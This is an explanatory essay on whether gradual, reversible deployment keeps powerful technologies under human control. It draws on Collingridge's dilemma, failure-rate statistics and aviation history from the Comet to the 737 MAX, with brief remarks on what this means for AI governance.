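# Slow deployment and human control of powerful technologies: historical cases and whether they apply to AI

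## The argument for introducing dangerous technologies slowly

Staged deployment means introducing a technology in steps, with each wider step depending on the results of the previous one. In drug trials, for example, a company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands, and stops if the results turn bad. Some writers on technology policy believe that people kept control of several more dangerous technologies in much the same way, by introducing each one gradually and noticing and correcting early mistakes before too much depended on the technology. This belief now matters to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because it suggests a way to live with a technology whose dangers nobody fully understands. Passenger jets, nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, ozone-destroying chemicals and self-driving cars all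 offer some evidence for or against it.

In this argument, people control a technology if they can find out what it is doing and can still change how they use it or give it up. Control doesn't require them to foresee everything or prevent all harm.

1. Nobody can predict all the harms of a new technology before people use it.
2. Limited use reveals harms that prediction missed.
3. The harm that limited use reveals is small enough to survive.
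4. When the harm appears, someone can still change course.
5. Therefore people who deploy a technology gradually and reversibly keep control of it.

Hardly anyone disputes that predictions miss some harms, but whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the technology. A harm that takes thirty years to appear will not show up in a two-year trial. The first serious accident may be too large to recover from. Or people may see the harm but already rely on the technology too heavily to give it up.

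Early aviation shows the importance of surviving the first mistakes. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, made many successful flights before he lost control of a glider, fell and broke his neck. The Wright brothers took up the problem after his death. The essay *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* recounts that they experimented with gliders for years before fitting a motor, because they thought they should solve control first. Wilbur Wright reasoned that once a pilot could control the machine in all conditions, a motor failure would mean a slow descent and a safe landing. Lilienthal had also gone step by step, but the Wrights ordered their steps so that a failure would be easier to survive.

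### Slow is not the same as reversible

A slow change can be harder to reverse than a fast one. A café that replaces its whole menu overnight can bring the old one back in the morning. A town that builds one house a year on a flood plain could stop in any given year, but after eighty years it has eighty houses, a school and a road, and nobody can move them when the river rises. Building slowly gave the town time to learn about the river, but acting on that knowledge became harder every year.

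Introducing a technology slowly may even make it harder to reverse. A post on the forum LessWrong, *slow takeoff effect on outcomes*, describes two ways gradual adoption of AI could go. People might come to treat AI as they treat nuclear power stations, as something that obviously needs extensive safety measures. Or each uneventful year might make the worriers look like alarmists, while society grows dependent on AI and unwilling to cut back. The author finds the second more plausible. This is conjecture, but long quiet periods commonly have this effect, as when eighty dry years persuaded the town to build the school.

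(The phrase "slow technology" also names an unrelated movement in design, which, as Hallnäs (2015) explains in *On the Philosophy of Slow Technology*, looks for slowness in the use of things instead of efficiency.)

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why change gets harder with time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people could change the technology easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called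 this the dilemma of control.

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design of cars and the rules for using them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are well known, but cars are hard to change.

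In between, the car became entrenched. So much else came to depend on it that changing it became slow and expensive. Part of the difficulty is technical, because changing a mature technology means changing the others that have grown up around it. There are also political obstacles. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. The people who would lose from a change therefore know who they are, and they organise well before those who would gain.

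It is hard to judge how binding the dilemma is because, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Collingridge is not very specific about what he means by "early" and "late". His own example of the car shows the problem. He treats 1908 as early, but Americans had registered about 8,000 cars in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910, so 1908 could also be called late.

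*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a weightier objection, which is that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks. The dilemma, in its strongest form, implies that societies can never do this. One reason they have succeeded is that a new technology doesn't always bring a new kind of harm. Even a disruptive innovation uses energy, burns fuel and leaves waste, and scientists already know how to trace those flows and what effects they have. Regulation usually came late ("We put millions of dirty cars on the road first"), but it did catch up.

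According to the article, catching up late counts as success only if the damage does not tip into sudden collapse or become permanent in the meantime. This is the third premise, about survivable harm, and regulatory skill cannot ensure that it holds. The article also finds that control has been harder where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people and governments reacted, and where the technology was a loose bundle of capabilities under one name. It puts AI in the last group.

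Writers on AI policy still start from Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", legal institutions' inability to keep up with technical change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm. It also notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, which many citations leave out.

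### Correctable decisions

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by improving forecasts, as most attempts do. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can finally justify a belief and that knowledge grows when people expose errors. On this view, mistakes about technology are certain to happen, so Collingridge advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes they can find soon and correct at little expense.

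Under the definition Croy quotes, people must be able to discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake must do only small damage that they can soon remove. A decision can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, the operators of a chemical plant may learn within minutes of a leak that they will never clean up, while a manufacturer may take twenty years to notice a fault that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon.

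Collingridge measured the second demand by control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. He was not entirely consistent in using the term. Genus and Stirling describe easily controlled decisions as having a low control cost, but in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge remarks that people usually have to pay for correctability with high control costs. He seems to use the term for both the cost of a remedy after a mistake and the cost of preparing beforehand so that the remedy will cost little. This report uses it only for the cost of the remedy.

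He therefore recommends keeping several technical options available, so that no single one becomes indispensable. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he recommends the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it fails. He also prefers systems made of many small units to those made of a few very large ones, and short lead times (the time from a decision to a working installation) to long ones.

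A longer lead time means that more units of a faulty design are started before the fault is discovered, even if the rate of starts is the same. Suppose a country starts building one power station every year, all to the same design, and the design has a fault that shows up after a year of operation. If a station takes one year to build, the country has started two when it discovers the fault. If a station takes ten years to build, the country has started eleven.

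Large units are often cheaper to run per unit of output, so a country that builds small ones gives up those savings. Croy also argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor or correct it. A developer in that position could not know which design was the most correctable or how much correctability was worth paying for, and the future mistakes might turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach and move faster. He concludes that the case for correctability needs some ability to predict, and that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue, without insisting that every option be correctable.

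Croy's objection is right about how much a society should spend on being able to change its mind, because Collingridge gives no way to decide the amount. Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge's criteria, taken strictly, could stop the development of new technologies altogether. The objection has less force against his ranking of options. A plant with a ten-year lead time and a huge fixed cost will be harder to abandon than one without them, and we can know this without foreseeing a particular harm such as smog. But Croy's argument does expose a problem in the numbered argument above, which starts by doubting predictions and then predicts that the first harms will be small enough to survive.

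### What gets in the way of correction

Entrenchment is the first obstacle on Collingridge's list, and Genus and Stirling think that later writers have neglected the others.

Competition between firms, states or regional blocs can narrow the range of options, because the rivals stop asking whether they want a technology and ask only who will perfect it first. Dogmatism can also protect an entrenched technology, because people with a stake in it find ways to avoid criticism. Collingridge thought that scientific experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they served the large organisations that commissioned them. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set an erroneous limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, there may be nobody in a position to discover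 the mistake, however much evidence accumulates.

Scale also matters. Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle, looking in each for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be efficient when they work, but society responds slowly and at great expense if they turn out to be a mistake.

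He also described a trap for cautious planners called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear shortages, so they forecast demand generously and build large plants to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast looks correct and the planners build again. More of the same technology looks like the safe choice each time, because the planners focus on avoiding shortages and overlook the harm of being stuck with that technology.

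### Muddling through

Much of this argument comes from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official making policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, decide how much of each value to give up for more of another, set out every possible policy, including abolishing markets, and choose the best. Or he could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and ignore most of the rest.

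Lindblom called the comprehensive way the "root" method. He called the modest way the "branch" method because it builds on the present situation in small steps. John Kay quotes his claim that "the root method is in fact not usable for complex policy questions". But Kay recalls that the management writer Ansoff reprinted the article mainly to mock people who followed its advice.

This approach came to be known as incrementalism. Besides small steps, Lindblom wanted the people affected by a decision to take part in it, each pushing for their own interests and adjusting to the others. These people notice when something has gone wrong, while central planners may not. Collingridge adopted both ideas. He thought that people should avoid decisions they cannot make incrementally, and that learning by trial and error requires separate interest groups that share power, each with a veto. Joseph Morone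 and Edward Woodhouse later applied a similar approach to nuclear power.

Collingridge is also weakest on the second half. Genus and Stirling object that he never says how to determine in advance who counts as "affected", or how those people can gain influence over decisions when others hold most of the power. This is a serious gap. Whoever set the exposure limit for lead, for example, would have had to think of the children who would grow up beside busy roads, and then give somebody the standing to argue for them. Without an answer, the premise that "someone can still change course" is rather empty, because the people harmed may not be the people able to act. Genus and Stirling also point out that a problem such as climate change seems to require urgent, large-scale change rather than small steps. They reply that small steps can add up, but concede that the tension remains.

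### How much use a safety claim needs

If political obstacles are overcome and everyone wants to learn from limited use, a short calculation shows how much they can learn about accidents.

Let each use of a technology carry the same small chance of failure, the rate, and let the uses be independent of one another. The chance of getting through n uses without a single failure is then very nearly

P(no failure) = e^(−rate × n).

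If a technology has been used n times without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. They conventionally rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The chance of no failures in n uses is about e^(−rate × n), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives rate × n = ln 20, or about 3.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, cautioned surgeons by applying the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a true risk anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. He thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation "the method of choice" on such evidence.

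The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, and the most likely value is lower. After 100 patients without an incident, the upper limit is 3%. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as the best estimate, which gives 0.4%. A hospital choosing between two routines may reasonably use the best estimate, but someone who has to show that a disaster is very unlikely needs the upper limit.

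Suppose a company installs a new kind of gas boiler in 300 homes and none explodes in the first year. The rule of three puts the explosion rate below 3/300, or one per hundred boilers per year, which is too high a limit to show that the boiler is safe. If the public will accept one explosion per 100,000 boilers per year, the company needs 300,000 boiler-years without an explosion to show that the boiler meets that standard. That would take a thousand years with 300 boilers, ten years with 30,000, or one year with 300,000, but in the last case 300,000 homes would have the boiler before the company had shown it was safe enough.

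So the premise that limited use reveals harm holds well for frequent harms but badly for rare ones. If one in 100,000 of these boilers exploded each year, there would be about a 0.3% chance of an explosion in the first 300 homes during their first year. Even if the boilers were ten times as dangerous, there would be about a 97% chance of completing the trial without an explosion.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that next year's boilers are the same as last year's and that people use them in the same way. If the company changes the valve, some of the record no longer applies, and nobody can say exactly how much. A defect that appears only after fifteen years of corrosion will not show in 300,000 boilers that are each a year old. If a technology must fail very rarely, the evidence of its reliability therefore has to come from extensive service experience (the record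 of how it performs in real use) with designs that hardly change. The sociologist John Downer starts from this difficulty in explaining why passenger jets are so safe.

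## Passenger jets: safety learned over decades of flying

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of jet, the manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that the aircraft's critical systems will almost never fail. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its guide to meeting the rules, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classifies a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight.

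Nobody can test whether a system meets this standard. A single unit would have to run for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. By the rule of three, it would have to run about three times as long without failing before its makers could claim with 95% confidence that it met the standard. With 10,000 units running side by side, the test would still take 34 years. Yet *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that jets have proved about as reliable as the regulators predicted.

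The billion has an odd history. According to the FAA, British regulators worked it out in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. A new design therefore had to keep such accidents below one in ten million hours. Checking every possible fault against that total would have been onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

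1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This derivation makes the paradox a little less strange. Downer holds that many types of jet have now flown enough for statisticians to check the regulators' figures against experience. Experience can confirm that a jet's systems together meet the total of one failure in ten million hours, but probably not the separate figures that engineers added up to get it. Checking the total takes 30 million hours of flight, which a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would complete in ten years. All the world's airliners together fly about 100 million hours a year, so even they would need about thirty years to show that one kind of failure meets the standard.

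### Multiplying small numbers

Manufacturers arrive at those separate figures by arithmetic. They install more than one of whatever must not fail, which engineers call redundancy, and multiply the probabilities of failure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a part with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. The chance that the part and its backup both fail is

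1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

A laboratory can measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but not one of 1 in 100 million. Multiplying two rates of 1 in 10,000 seems to give that lower figure without further testing.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several parts is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't make another's more likely. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one. The industry had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The crew glided down out of the ash, restarted the engines and landed at Jakarta. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups at once.

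Seven years later, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of the separate hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart and the debris disabled all three systems. The crew steered towards an airport in Iowa by varying the thrust of the remaining engines, but the aircraft crashed on landing and 111 of the 296 people on board died. The industry had held that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would rule out a triple hydraulic failure. The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets manufacturers disregard a possible failure under a standard worded almost identically.

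Multiplying failure probabilities can greatly understate the risk if errors are not independent. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, gave an example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Three versions of a control program run once a second and vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the errors are independent, but could fail as often as once in a hundred hours if they are not. Testing each version separately would not show which case applies.

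Testing the versions together can't practically confirm that they fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply that two fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a laboratory could run the system for a hundred years and would most likely see no joint failure. Joint failures are common enough to count in less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one such program, ran each on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

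Designers try to keep backups independent by separating them physically, supplying them from different power sources, or giving the same task to teams who use different methods. The FAA also forbids a design in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, and lists causes that could disable several backups at once, including fire, leaking fluids and maintenance mistakes. These precautions help, but designers can only guard against causes that somebody has thought of, and before 1982 nobody had thought of volcanic ash.

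### What the industry does instead

Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that the industry's reliability doesn't come from this arithmetic. In practice, regulators get most of their confidence from service experience. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed, check that the new one differs only slightly, and expect it to do about as well. They can rely on past performance because the industry is reluctant to depart from a design whose failures are already known, which Downer calls design stability. Manufacturers have refined the same basic aircraft for some seventy years. They also investigate their failures with unusual persistence, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to learn why an aircraft crashed.

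These habits depend on one another. An industry that flew often but never investigated crashes would know its crash rate and could predict that it would continue, but would have no way to make its aircraft safer. If it investigated every crash but then redesigned the aircraft from scratch, most of the lessons would be useless, because they tend to concern details such as the spacing of rivets. If it kept the design fixed but seldom flew, the rare combinations of circumstances that expose hidden faults would almost never occur.

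The FAA's guidance supports this account. For simple and conventional equipment, the agency allows a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable by citing satisfactory service experience with similar systems, provided the design and operating conditions are closely alike. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough. The agency is more candid about its reliance on the past than Downer suggests when he says it presents its assessments as if they came from tests and models.

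*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the Aloha Airlines Flight 243 accident to explain why flying reveals faults that tests miss. In April 1988, the plane, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about eighteen feet of its cabin roof tore away. The pilots landed it, and the only person killed was a flight attendant swept out by the wind.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to withstand tears of up to 40 inches, because it expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. Straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares and were supposed to divert a spreading crack so that only a small flap would open. Boeing's engineers had driven 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin had flapped open as intended. They had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected the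 aircraft to make, without producing a major crack.

But the test fuselage was new, well glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old and flew short hops through salt air, and the glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly. Salt water crept into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivet holes and joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Boeing's engineers could have found this weakness by testing old, badly glued fuselages in salt air for two decades, but they had no particular reason to choose that test. After the accident they knew what to look for, and the industry changed how it inspected ageing aircraft.

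Downer's explanation leaves out some of the reasons flying became safer. He cites an NTSB estimate that pilots initiated 43% of fatal jetliner accidents, and there were at least 43 cases between 1992 and 2002 in which a large jet under control flew into the ground. Better simulators, new ways of dividing work between the two pilots and alarms that warn of rising terrain have all reduced such accidents. Some of these were innovations, but a manufacturer can add an alarm without changing how the aircraft flies, so the service experience of the older aircraft still applies.

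Jets also suit this way of learning because, in the terms of the argument for staged deployment, the first harms are survivable and someone can still change course. A crash may kill several hundred people, but the industry and the society around it survive to study the wreck. The rest of the fleet can stay on the ground during the investigation to prevent further harm.

### The Comet

The loss of the first jet airliners shows how hard people may have to work to learn from a failure. The British manufacturer de Havilland put its Comet into service in 1952. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, three Comets broke up in flight: one near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people; one near Elba in January 1954, killing 35; and one near Naples that April, killing 21.

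An inquiry put the first loss down to a thunderstorm. After the second, the airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and engineers reinforced about sixty parts that they thought might be to blame. They were guessing. Flights resumed in March, and the Naples aircraft broke up on 8 April. (Downer writes that flights stopped only after Naples, which leaves out this first grounding and makes the British look more careless than they were. They had stopped in time but restarted without an explanation.)

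The second investigation was much larger. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, searchers used underwater television cameras for the first time, and by the end of August 1954 they had raised 70% of the Elba wreck. Investigators also submerged a complete fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would not explode if it burst. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. According to the minister's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1955), the court found that metal fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft's pressure cabin. The court could not give a definite cause for the Naples crash because nobody had been able to salvage the wreckage.

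De Havilland had also tested for fatigue. A section of cabin had withstood more than 15,000 cycles of pressure, far more than any Comet had flown. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice its normal pressure to prove that it was strong enough. That load had stretched the metal around the corners of the openings, which, unknown to the engineers, made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft airlines were flying.

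The problem was high stress at the corners of openings. The crack in the Elba wreck started at an opening in the roof for a radio aerial. Popular accounts blame square windows, but the windows had rounded corners.

Anyone, including de Havilland's competitors, could buy the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) for eight shillings. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, but the larger Boeing 707 followed three weeks later and soon took most of the market. The whole industry learned from accidents that had killed Comet passengers and damaged de Havilland's business.

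### Waiting for others to try it first

After the Comet, manufacturers had good reason to let others try new technologies first. Downer's main examples of this caution are fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electrically, and composites, light materials such as carbon fibre set in resin. Both save fuel by reducing weight, and airlines compete fiercely on fuel efficiency, but manufacturers still waited until armed forces had used them for decades.

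Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire to airliners with the A320 in 1988. Manufacturers adopted composites gradually, using them for rudders and tail fins long before Boeing built most of the fuselage and wings of the 787 from them. The 787 entered service in 2011. Switching from aluminium to composites meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages, dents and cracks, and how to repair it. Starting with parts such as rudders let engineers build up comparable knowledge of composites while most of the aircraft was still metal.

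This is staged deployment, but the early stages took place outside civil aviation. Military pilots accepted risks that airline passengers would not have, so civil aviation's record understates how dangerous the learning was.

### Concorde and the limits of one crash

Concorde's design departed from nearly everything engineers had learned from earlier jets. It flew far higher than other airliners and more than twice as fast. Its thin triangular wings forced it to land at a steep angle, so its nose drooped to let the pilots see the runway. Friction with the air heated its skin, so it needed special alloys. It also had an electrical flight control system twelve years before the A320.

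Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional jets because it abandoned a proven design. Many people remember it as safe because it flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. But Downer notes that only 14 Concordes ever entered service and that they made about 50,000 flights in all. The Boeing 737 made thousands of times as many in the same years.

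Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, whereas conventional jets of the period had very roughly one fatal accident per million flights. But a rate estimated from a single crash is very uncertain, because fleets with the same true rate could by chance have no crashes in 50,000 flights, or two or three. The usual 95% interval for one observed event is 0.025 to 5.57 expected events, which over 50,000 flights is about 0.5 to 110 crashes per million. Concorde could therefore have been anywhere from about as safe as its contemporaries to about a hundred times more dangerous.

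Another way to see the weakness is to suppose that Concorde really was as safe as a jet that crashes once in a million flights. The chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would then be

1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. That is suggestive, but it falls well short of proof that Concorde was ten times as dangerous. On the day before the Paris crash, the same method would have given Concorde a perfect record and an upper limit of 60 crashes per million flights. The record was too short to justify either its reputation for safety or Downer's estimate.

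The way the aircraft crashed is better evidence for his view. A tyre ran over a strip of metal on the runway and burst, a heavy piece of rubber struck the wing, and fuel poured from a ruptured tank and caught fire. Concorde took off unusually fast, which was hard on its tyres, and French investigators counted more than fifty earlier tyre failures, several of which had led to a punctured tank. That many failures can support a conclusion that a single event can't. The manufacturers and regulators had therefore had warning from experience, but the changes they made in response proved too small. After the crash, engineers lined the tanks and fitted stronger tyres, and Concorde flew again for less than two years.

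### Earning the right to cross an ocean

The rules for flying twin-engined jets far from an airport are perhaps aviation's clearest example of staged deployment. A jet with two engines can be safer than one with four, which Downer illustrates with deliberately unreliable engines. In his example, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and a single working engine is enough to fly on. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. Boeing made a similar argument, with realistic numbers, for giving its 777 only two engines.

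Over an ocean, though, a twin-engine plane that loses one engine depends entirely on the other until it can land. In 1953, when airliners had piston engines that failed often, American regulators required twin-engine planes to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and from 1985 the FAA extended the limit in steps. The rules became known as ETOPS, from "extended-range twin-engine operations".

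| Year | American limit for twin-engined jets | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | Ordinary certification |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | At most about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet; normally a year's experience by the airline with that aircraft and engine |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most about 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours; normally a year of flying under the 120-minute limit |
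| 1995 | 180 minutes from entry into service, for the Boeing 777 | An extended programme of engine and flight tests in place of airline service |
| 2007 | More than 180 minutes | At most about 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours; existing approval for 180 minutes |

Regulators require a lower shutdown rate as the permitted distance grows because a longer diversion leaves more time for the second engine to stop. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops in a given hour is 0.00004, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 2.4 in a billion per flight hour that both stop, which is close to the standard for catastrophic failures. Doubling the permitted distance without requiring better engines would have doubled that risk.

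The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and the rules are meant to keep them that way. Downer notes, for example, that airlines must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. This makes it less likely that one mistake will be repeated on every engine, as happened on a Lockheed L-1011 when the same staff checked all three engines and left the same oil seals off each one.

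The two engines' fuel supplies are harder to separate. In August 2001 an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic leaked fuel near its right engine until both engines stopped, and the pilots glided 115 miles to the Azores. In January 2008 ice in the fuel system of a Boeing 777 restricted the flow to both engines as it approached London, and the plane came down just short of the runway. Nobody died in either accident. Regulators had been right that two healthy engines would hardly ever fail by coincidence, but a fuel problem could still make both fail.

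Regulators can also shorten the distance again. In 2018 they found that some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 had compressor blades that might crack if the engine ran at high power for a long time. When one engine stops, the other has to run that way, so the first failure would have made a second more likely. The FAA cut the limit for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines had to replan routes and lease other aircraft, which cost them money, but the FAA was able to act before a crash. Granting the longer limit had therefore been a correctable decision in Collingridge's terms.

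The 777 was an exception to the pattern. Based on tests, the FAA let it fly up to 180 minutes from an airport before it had carried any passengers. European regulators were more cautious, starting with a limit of 120 minutes and requiring a year of experience before extending it. The aircraft went on to have an excellent record, but the first 777s in service had Pratt & Whitney engines developed from a family that airlines already used. Their success therefore doesn't show that tests could replace experience for an unfamiliar design.

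### How safe flying has become

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. There was about one accident, fatal or not, for every 880,000 flights. The average for 2020 to 2024 was one per 810,000 flights, compared with one per 456,000 for 2011 to 2015.

Fatal accidents are now so rare that the yearly count mostly reflects luck. IATA counted only one in 2023. Still, seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights imply a rate between roughly 0.07 and 0.36 per million. The upper bound is about five times the lower one, compared with more than two hundred times for Concorde. With this much flying, the industry can tell fairly quickly whether it is getting safer or more dangerous overall, though the overall rate may not reveal a fault in one new model.

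### The 737 MAX

Boeing first flew the 737 in 1967 and has updated it ever since. The MAX version, which the FAA approved in 2017, had larger and more efficient engines. They would not fit under the low wing in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more readily than on earlier 737s. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like those earlier aircraft. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

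Boeing had strong reasons to keep the MAX officially similar to the older model. It could then seek approval for changes to an existing type, which is quicker than certifying a new one. Airlines could also move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was required. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

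Early in development, the software could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. It could act again after a pause. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing had already used software of the same name on its KC-46 military tanker, but that version compared two sensors.

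The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not catch this because Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. A system with that grade could depend on a single sensor. Boeing chose the grade based on a guess that surprised pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. Its long experience with the 737 was little help, because pilots had not faced this kind of surprise in earlier 737s.

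On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

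The first crash had seemed to be the result of poor maintenance and pilots missing a known procedure. Mechanics had just replaced the sensor with one that was badly calibrated. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric motor that tilts the tail, and landed safely. Within days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind their pilots of that procedure, and Boeing began rewriting the software.

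In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years, if nobody fixed the software. Officials judged that the reminder would contain the risk until the new software was ready. In Ethiopia the pilots did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand.

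The Concorde case doesn't excuse this delay. One crash is too little data to estimate a crash rate, but the flight recorder had shown investigators how the MAX crashed, and every other MAX had the same software and the same dependence on one sensor. The Comet investigators had to raise a wreck from the seabed to learn as much about their aircraft. Once people know the mechanism, waiting for a second crash adds little to their knowledge. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. It returned with software that compared both sensors and acted only once each time they showed the nose too high, and the FAA now required simulator training.

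Each change to the MAX looked modest beside fifty years of 737s, which is how a large step can pass as a small one. The FAA's guidance on modified aircraft leaves room for it. For any change, a manufacturer must assess the effect on the existing safety analysis, and the result can be as little as a statement that the old analysis still applies. In Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* — 

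his essay on a later Boeing failure — the difficulty is one of definition: regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but they can never say perfectly what a light modification is. The manufacturer makes much of that judgement, and it saves money when the answer is "light".

The size of a step is better measured by how much of the old evidence it makes irrelevant than by how many parts it alters. A new seat fabric affects almost none of that evidence. MCAS was a few lines of software and no new sensors, but it let a computer repeatedly tilt the tail based on a single sensor's reading, and half a century of safe 737 flights provided no evidence about how pilots would cope with that. Had Boeing and the FAA treated the software as new, they would have had to test it on pilots who weren't expecting it. Instead, pilots at two airlines had to deal with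 it misfiring on passenger flights, and two planes crashed.

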